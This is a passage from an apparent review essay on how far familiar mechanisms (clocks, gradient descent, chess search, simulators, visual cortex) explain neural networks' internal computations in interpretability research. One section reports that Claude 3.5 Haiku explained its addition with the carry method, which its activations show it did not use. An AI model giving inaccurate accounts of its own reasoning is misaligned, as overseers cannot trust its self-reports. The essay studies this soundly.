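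The focus on circles may have hidden other arrangements. Zhong and colleagues classified only networks that passed a strict test for whether their vectors formed nearly perfect circles. Of their one-layer transformers, 34% passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged their numbers along lines or in looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That may be right for the networks people choose to analyse, but it doesn't establish the same regularity for all networks that learn the task.

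### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They draw their analogy from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose we want a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number for any pair of remainders, because $91 = 7 \times 13$ and 7 and 13 share no factor.

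The team first guessed that networks would use this theorem when the modulus has factors. Early results seemed to support this, since the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But a network often learned only one such frequency along with several that do not divide the modulus, and neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The team therefore relaxed the theorem by replacing its cosets (exact lists like 3, 10, 17, 24) with "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles.

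This works even for 59, which is prime and has no factors to use. On the circle with $k = 17$, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, so the numbers nearest to 10 are 55, 3, 17 and 24. On the circle with $k = 44$, neighbours differ by 4, and the nearest numbers are 2, 6, 14 and 18. Only 10 is in both groups. Real neurons respond to a much wider arc, and more weakly towards its ends, so the network adds up graded evidence rather than ruling numbers out one by one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares a similar process in two-layer networks to majority voting.

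McCracken and colleagues also proved how few circles are enough. Suppose that a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random for a modulus $n$. The right answer then beats every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of the highest possible score, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a modulus of $n = 59$, a network needs four frequencies to give the correct answer an even chance of winning by a tenth of the highest score, and only eight for a modulus a hundred times larger. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime.

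Here a familiar theorem helped researchers find something, but only after they dropped the condition it depends on. They kept the idea of combining several coarse clues, which they can state and test without mentioning remainders. The idea is also broad, since McCracken and colleagues accept that the clues may come from "very different pizza or clock circuits". The difference that Zhong and colleagues found between those circuits therefore remains.

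Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock circuit occurs in practice. They start from what a neuron in the first layer after attention receives before it applies ReLU, which is roughly

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_1) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_2).$$

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if $\phi_1 = \phi_2$ in every neuron, the neurons for one frequency together encode only the midpoint of $a$ and $b$, which is the pizza. If the two shifts vary independently, the neurons encode each number's circle separately, and the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The neurons don't encode $\cos w_k(a+b)$ in either case, as they would in a clock if attention had already done the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a group of neurons in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues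 had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in that group, and the points formed the pizza's disc.

That result is striking, but the rest of their evidence is more mixed. They trained hundreds of networks and compared where on the grid of inputs the neurons respond most strongly. On a scale where 0 means no difference, networks with fixed and with ordinary attention were 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from networks that keep the two inputs separate. But the small difference was statistically significant. When they compared the networks by gradient symmetricity instead, the distance between fixed and ordinary attention was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference. They reply that neither of the older measurements always separates the two kinds of network, which is true but doesn't explain why gradient symmetricity separates them so well on average.

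They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention do respond to $a+b$ directly, and conclude that attention multiplies weakly. To extract $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, they assumed the formula above, which excludes a clock. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well that formula fits. McCracken and colleagues found that it fits the first layer very well across many settings, but the two papers share several authors, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

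*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with several different learning rules and found a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 every time, far on the clock's side of the line. Adding the pizza's formulas to the ordinary trigonometric ones improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial pizza. These networks clearly do not use the pizza algorithm, but they may not use the clock algorithm either, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks which keep the two circles separate also score high on distance irrelevance.

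Everyone agrees that the networks in question represent numbers as points on circles and give the highest score to $a+b$, but they still disagree about how much of the multiplication happens in attention, before the neurons. Whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how strictly we define "adding like a clock". If the definition requires only a score that peaks where the angles add up, Model A meets it too. If the network must add the angles before the first layer of neurons, few networks may meet it, and perhaps none do so completely.

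### Shuffling cards

Addition modulo 59 is the simplest case of a wider task, computing the operation of a group. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member changes nothing when combined with another, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The ways of shuffling five cards form a group with 120 members. One shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle, and a network can learn to identify that shuffle for all 14,400 pairs. The result depends on the order of the two shuffles, so the task can't be represented as adding hours on a clock face.

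Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, carried the earlier mechanism over by replacing angles with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each member $a$ of a group by a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. On this account, a network multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

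where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the entries on the diagonal and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. If $c$ is right, the three matrices cancel out and the score is at its highest. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula becomes $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is the clock's score again.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same task and found a different mechanism. For example, if the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth place, the two together move the top card to fifth place. Only 24 of the 120 shuffles do that, and those 24 form a coset. A few facts like this leave only one possible answer. McCracken and colleagues argue that this result refutes the claim that networks use the matrix method for every group, and that it supports their own approximate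 cosets.

The matrix account was a reasonable analogy because it extended a known mechanism to a closely related task and the mathematics fitted perfectly. But if Stander and colleagues are right, it led researchers to see matrix multiplication in networks that were doing something cruder.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each of these accounts captures part of the mechanism. Their explanation uses sets of vectors that each matrix only rearranges. With three cards, for example, the matrices rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, so each one sends corners to corners. The shuffles that send one particular corner to another particular corner form a coset, so a network that tracks the corners uses both matrices and cosets. According to the paper's list of contributions, Jacob Drori pushed the team to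 study the structure of the network's weights, predicted that some of the weights would form such a set of vectors, and noticed that two groups of them varied independently. The team had plenty of mathematics to draw on, but no everyday mechanism seems to have guided them.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by how much each one helps to prove about a network. The simplest way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers, which requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to skip most of the inputs, so it needs guarantees, based on the weights, about what the network will do on them, and a good explanation supplies these guarantees.

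*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. They then check how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation it takes. The program uses the worst case wherever the weights don't behave as the explanation describes, so a wrong explanation produces a bound that is true but useless, such as "at least 0%". The result doesn't depend on whether anyone has seen a similar mechanism before.

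Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds on performance. A serious obstacle is that a real network deviates from any simple description in many small, patternless ways, and a proof that assumes the worst about each soon gives only a weak bound.

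For networks trained on shuffles of five cards, Wu and colleagues' proof takes about a third as long as checking every pair. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone. This is the best evidence that their account improves on both. For the other 55% of networks, the result is harder to interpret, since a weak bound may mean that the explanation is wrong or only that small deviations have added up. A strong bound also doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one that fits, so the problem of non-identifiability remains.

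The search for a proof can produce an analogy. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a bound for pizza networks that did not require treating the layer of neurons as a black box. They found that the layer works like the school method for estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and the sum approximates an integral whose exact value is the pizza's score. This comparison, which nobody had proposed when the pizza was named, came from trying to describe precisely what the neurons do. It explained a part of the computation that both the clock and pizza analogies had left out.

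### Addition in language models

Nobody trains a large language model only to add, and it has no reason to start again from 0 at 59 or 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless went looking for the clock in three such models, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that the models represent a number $a$ between 0 and 99 by its size together with its position on four circles:

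$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

A point that moves around a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Position on the circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit. In 36 + 59, for instance, 6 tenths of a turn plus 9 tenths make one and a half turns, which ends at 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark overwrote a number's activations with values from the helix formula and found that this restored much of the effect of the real activations. They concluded that the models add with a version of the clock. Their evidence is stronger for the helix than for the adding, because showing how a model stores two numbers is much easier than tracing every step by which it combines them.

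In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They looked at the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in several language models and found that each follows a simple rule of thumb. One neuron may fire when an input is in a certain range, another when the result ends in a certain digit, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron can do a sum, but together these rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", account for most of the models' accuracy.

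The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a neuron in a Llama model that fires for both 06:00 and 16:00 when the model calculates what time it will be some hours later. We can correctly describe this as a rule of thumb for numbers that end in 6 or as a wave that repeats every 10 steps. The neuron follows the same pattern in questions about months or weekdays. We would most expect to find a clock in questions about hours, but a researcher who looked only for a circle with 12 or 24 marks would have missed this mechanism.

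*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes these findings as evidence of a general algorithm, which gives us some reason to trust the model on sums it has not seen. This goes a little beyond the measurements. For ordinary addition, swapping activations at this point in the model gave the predicted answer only about 60% of the time, possibly because the model has already started to merge the two numbers there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

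*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the size of the answer. A parallel path uses only the last digits, and contains a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, so the answer must end in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The researchers found the same last-digit feature active in text that contained no written sum, such as a list of citations where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number.

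When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace contains no such step. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately, during training that rewarded only the right next token. Carrying the one is more familiar than a helix or a clock, always gives the right answer, and is the model's own explanation, so someone who judged explanations by their familiarity or by whether they predict the right sums would have no reason to doubt it. We can only reject it by looking at the activations, where the last digit of the answer does not depend on a carry and the estimate of the answer's size does not depend on the last digit.

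## Networks compared with optimisers, search procedures and simulators

Comparing a network to a clock commits a researcher to two main claims, that the network stores numbers as angles and that it adds them. Comparing it to an optimiser, a search procedure or a simulator involves more claims, because these machines are more complicated. An optimiser keeps a candidate solution, measures its error and changes it step by step to reduce that error. A search procedure generates possible moves, works out where each one leads, scores the results and picks the best. A simulator records the state of a system, such as a board game or a group of planets, and updates the record by repeatedly applying the same rules. A network may have some parts of one of these machines without the others.

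### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a prompt in which "bar" follows a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter, and "foo" follows a sentence about a gorgeous evening with old friends. After a dozen such lines, a model labels a new complaint "bar", though nothing in its training gave the word that meaning and its weights have not changed.

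Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that in-context learning is also gradient descent, performed in the activations while the model reads the prompt. If so, the network should give the same answer as a small model trained with a few steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

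They began with linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, in which a hidden linear rule turns an input $x_i$ into an output $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, on half the average squared error. Its prediction for $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}\Big)\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

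The expression in large brackets is the model's new weights. The right-hand side gives the same prediction without calculating those weights, and an attention head can compute it directly. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys and the example outputs are the values, so the head's weighted sum of values is the prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues had to leave out only the softmax, the step that makes the attention weights sum to one.

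Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3, and the step size is 0.4. Gradient descent raises the single weight from 0 to $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$ and predicts 6. The attention head computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3)$, which is also 6.

This construction shows what an attention layer could do. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on random regression tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse at the same rate.

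Networks with two and five layers predicted better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. For the five-layer network they tuned two numbers per layer, and averaging the network's weights with those of GD++ now raised the error. GD++ therefore matches the five-layer network's outputs better than its weights. The match was also weaker in networks with softmax.

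Theorists have since shown why a single layer ends up this way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that, for Gaussian inputs, one gradient step gives the lowest training loss a single linear attention layer can reach. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which rescales different directions by different amounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this rescaling can suit the inputs typical in training. Such a layer performs a version of gradient descent fitted to its training tasks and may do badly on others.

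We can therefore say literally that this layer outputs what a linear model would predict after one gradient step. But von Oswald and colleagues also discuss another reading of the same formula, in which the layer compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' outputs in proportion to their similarity. The layer never stores the linear model's weights, and when those weights start at zero it doesn't need to calculate any errors, because each example's error is its output with the sign reversed. With several layers, each layer in the construction replaces the example outputs with the part that the linear model still gets wrong, so we could distinguish the two readings by looking for those remaining errors in the activations.

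### Do language models learn from prompts this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that two claims had become confused. One is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent. The other is that the weights of ordinary language models do so, even though these models are trained on text rather than lists of regression problems.

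Shen and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt the second claim. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weakened by the fact that the construction fixes only certain products of matrices, so the same calculation in rotated coordinates would contain few zeros. Their argument about order is better. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMa-7B's answers changed when the examples in the prompt were rearranged. Reordering also changed the answers more than it did when the model was fine-tuned with methods that take examples a few at a time.

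Shen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of learning directly by putting up to eight examples in LLaMa-7B's prompt and separately fine-tuning the model on the same examples. The model's ten most likely next words differed more between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. On four datasets, fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 examples gave accuracies between 65% and 75%, comparable to prompting with a few examples.

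This is good evidence that learning from a prompt is not the same as fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues, who described a small linear model represented inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning only the value weights of one layer, but they acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network that might contain such a model.

More recent comparisons of behaviour have had mixed results. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models can generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages and found that the two methods favour similar generalisations, but less so as the model sees more examples and learns the language better.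 In *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), in-context learning behaved both like classifiers trained by gradient descent and like classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest examples. This is not surprising given the two readings of the one-step formula, and it means that behaviour alone is unlikely to settle the question.

Gao and Gao looked inside three language models with three to four billion parameters and found a mechanism that resembles a lookup table. As a model reads the labelled examples in the prompt, about twenty attention heads write the class of each sentence, such as complaint or compliment, into the activations at the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety later heads find the labels whose stored class matches and copy them. When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with one of the opposite class, the odds of the right label against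 the wrong one fell by a factor of about 18, while replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed almost nothing. They reproduced about four fifths of the drop, on a logarithmic scale, by leaving the prompt unchanged and patching only the keys at the labels in the upper layers.

The one-step formula also matches a query with stored keys and copies the values, so someone defending the optimiser analogy can call this lookup a kind of gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes something similar for classification, using a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs). But the lookup has parts that gradient descent does not predict. About two dozen heads lower the score of whichever label came last, and the lookup barely works unless an earlier signal indicates that some label has appeared twice. Gao and Gao's account also contains no step that measures an error and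 corrects it. Their account covers only the choice between two labels, and models may handle other tasks differently.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on sequences in which a hidden state changes at random and produces each visible symbol. The models' predictions usually approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but none of the candidate algorithms, including several that learn by gradient descent, matched the models in all 75 settings. They also proved that a transformer can run three of the candidate kinds of algorithm, so a proof that a transformer can do something is little evidence that it does. They could read information about an algorithm from the models' early layers even when later layers bypassed it.

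Other researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for example, treats a model's output as the result of weighing hypotheses about which concept the prompt illustrates. A model could produce that output by gradient descent, by lookup or in some other way, so the gradient-descent claim remains unproven for language models, although it is true of small linear layers trained on regression.

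### Looking ahead in chess

A conventional chess engine lists the legal moves, plays each one on an internal board, considers the replies, scores the resulting positions and works back to the best first move. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines this kind of search with a neural network that suggests moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network receives one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass.

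If the network looks ahead, it should represent a later move while choosing the present one, and its choice should depend on that representation. If it does not look ahead, it might only recognise promising patterns in the current position. To separate these possibilities, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine its activations at h4 while it was choosing the knight move.

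They first made a small change to each position, chosen to alter the network's preferred move while hardly affecting the weaker version. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

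One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. They also trained a probe that predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

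The interventions show that the network uses this information, so it literally looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles with one clear solution, so their experiments don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also did not test whether it compares several lines of play, and could not say how it finds the third move, so it remains unclear whether it searches. The developers trained it to reproduce the results of an earlier version's search, but a network can learn to do that without learning to search, so we can infer little from its training about whether it does.

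Later work strengthens the comparison with a chess engine in one respect and weakens it in another. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles it calls "forgotten", and concludes that learned priors override look-ahead in this network. An engine's search decides its move, but look-ahead seems to be only one of several influences on this network's move, so we could not always predict the move from the look-ahead.

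### Plans for boxes and rhymes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play it using only reward, without building in a planner or a model of what each push will do. These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry activations from one time step to the next. If such a network plans, extra steps before its first move should help. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that one network's success rate rose by 4.7% when it received the opening picture ten times.

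Extra time could help for other reasons, so researchers also looked for the plans themselves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes that use the activations for each square of the warehouse to predict which way the player or a box will go. The researchers then edited the activations and measured how often the player's next action changed to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar experiments, in which edits to the player's route were very successful. Edits to the boxes' routes worked less often, but still significantly more often than random edits.

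The path-channels paper also examined the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some channels of activations represent paths, and some kernels extend plans. These findings are closer to a procedure than anything researchers have found in the chess network, because they identify the parts that do the planning as well as the plan those parts produce. Since the edits also redirect the player, "plans" literally describes what this network does.

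In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and asked for the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Without intervention, the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending with "green".

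The model therefore chose a word in advance and wrote towards it, which is a plan in the everyday sense. It also had two candidate words active at once, which looks a little like search. But the researchers did not show that the model drafted a line for each word and compared the drafts. It may just have picked the word with the stronger association.

### The board in an Othello model

Othello-GPT, the model in the story of the crow, has to predict legal moves. Each move must capture at least one straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the legal moves depend on who owns which square. An ordinary Othello program simulates the game by storing the board and updating it after every move. If the network does the same, it should represent the board, and changing that representation should change the moves it predicts.

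*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the original Othello experiments, in which non-linear probes could read the board from the activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes were enough if they classified each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The earlier probes had classified discs as black or white. When the second group of researchers added a vector that marked an empty square as occupied by the current player, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on the game also learned the layout of the board.

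These results support the literal claim that Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it, but they don't show that it updates the record move by move, as a program would. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board even from a model with one layer. Such a model can't work out the board after one move and use the result for the next, so it must estimate each square from the whole list of moves at once.

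Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's calculations found many local rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report that jylin04 and colleagues described the network in 2024 as running "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for the neurons that follow such rules. One rule might be that if the last move was A4, the opponent had B4 and the player had C4, then B4 now belongs to the player. A program can cover this case and every similar one with a single instruction, but a network that works by local rules needs a different rule for each place and pattern, and will make mistakes where it lacks one. It can still choose a legal move over 99% of the time, as Othello-GPT does, if the missing rules concern rare positions.

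Vafa and colleagues tested whether models trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned each model on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled others. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training on the game scored 0.71.

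They suggest that the models group together boards that allow the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to predict the whole board, even its wrong boards often allowed exactly the right set of moves. This doesn't contradict the experiments with edited boards, because a network can use a record of the board to choose legal moves and still not use it when trained on a different task.

### Orbits without Newton's law

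Vafa and colleagues based their best-known test on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also governs much else,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A simulator based on Newton's law would keep track of masses, positions and velocities, and calculate the force at each step.

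Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system. If it already calculated something like forces, it should have learned this from few examples, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

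They also fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered the correct law every time.

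Planets in the simulation do not pull on one another, and a light planet follows almost the same path round the sun as a heavy one. A model given only positions therefore has little chance of working out a planet's mass, although the force depends on it. This makes the test harder than it may seem and could explain poor estimates of the force. It also makes the comparison model's success less telling. It doesn't explain as well why some of the formulas leave out distance, which the model could work out from the positions.

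Kepler's geometry also describes the simulated orbits very well, so a model can predict them without calculating any forces. This model's high accuracy was therefore never good evidence that it calculated forces. The results fit a collection of separate rules better than they fit a simulator based on Newton's law, but Vafa and colleagues did not trace how the model calculates its predictions, so we don't know what those rules are.

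### What a network represents and how it computes

| Comparison | What is literally true | What the stronger comparison still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model as optimiser | it learns from examples in the prompt | an internal model whose error falls from layer to layer |
| Chess network as search procedure | it represents a later move and uses it | evidence that it scores several lines and chooses between them |
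| Claude 3.5 Haiku as search procedure | it picks a rhyme and writes towards it | evidence that it tries out different lines |
| Othello-GPT as simulator | it keeps a record of the board and uses it | one updating rule that works all over the board |
| Orbit model as simulator | it predicts positions | the same law of force in every sample |

In chess and Othello, the comparison correctly described what the network represents, but it has been a poor or untested guide to how the network computes it. We could say the same of language models that store numbers on a helix and add them with many rules of thumb.

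A task often requires the representation that is found in the network. Legal moves in Othello depend on who owns which squares, so any network that predicts them well will carry that information, however it gets it. Finding a board in the activations therefore gives less support to the idea of a simulator than it seems to. Finding that a chess network represents later moves is more informative, because a network could in principle choose good moves without representing later ones.

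Representations are also easier to test than procedures, as in the work on the helix. A familiar mechanism suggests one set of steps, and a researcher who finds the representation of the board she expected can become too confident that the network also follows those steps.

The single linear attention layer is an exception to this pattern. The comparison with gradient descent predicted the layer's calculation almost exactly, but the linear model that gradient descent is supposed to train does not appear in the activations.

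## Networks compared with brains

People designed chess engines and gradient descent, so they know exactly how these work, but neuroscientists are still working out how the brain works. When researchers liken part of a network to part of a brain, the comparison can explain only as much as neuroscience has already explained.

Interpretability researchers use findings about brains to explain networks, which is the use this report examines. Many neuroscientists do the reverse and treat a network, which they can inspect completely, as a model of a brain. Their work is relevant here because it includes most of the attempts to measure how similar networks and brains are.

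The artificial neuron itself began as a simplified brain cell. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, trace it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in the early 1940s, and give the usual approximation for a cell in the visual system:

$$n_i(x) = N\Big[\sum_j a_{ji}\,n_j(x) + b\Big].$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is how fast cell $i$ fires when the animal sees image $x$, $a_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from cell $j$, $b$ is a constant, and $N$ is a simple function such as ReLU. Cao and Yamins accept that the formula is only roughly true of real cells. Artificial neurons follow it exactly because engineers build them that way, so we can say what an artificial neuron does without mentioning brain cells.

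### Edges and curves

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge or bar at one particular angle. Networks trained to label photographs develop units in their early layers that do much the same. Researchers describe both with a Gabor function,

$$g(x,y) \propto \exp\Big[-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}\Big]\exp\big[2\pi i f\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)\big],$$

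where $x$ and $y$ give a position in the image, $\theta$ is the angle of the edge and $f$ is how closely spaced its stripes are. Part of this likeness is there by design, since engineers copied from the visual cortex the idea that each unit should examine one small patch of the image. But they did not tell the units to look for edges.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron in the first five layers, the team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then sorted the neurons into families by what the images showed. Some neurons seemed to detect curves. The team followed these neurons' connections back towards the input and found that edge filters combine into lines, which combine with rough early curves to form curves.

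The neurons might have been responding only to a few particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves and found that colour and fill made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's description, and it responded to the same images in a very similar way. Kästner and Crook regard this copy as a severe test, which the description would probably have failed if it had been wrong. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe its algorithm.

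Those sentences do not mention the brain. We could delete every reference to the visual cortex and still build the copy and predict its responses. Researchers may have learned from neuroscience what to expect in the early layers, but the explanation depends only on edges, lines and curves. The comparison is also inaccurate about how the detectors arise. Kästner and Crook note that a convolutional network uses one set of weights for the same detector everywhere in the image, whereas each neuron in a brain has to learn its own.

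### Place cells for a line of text

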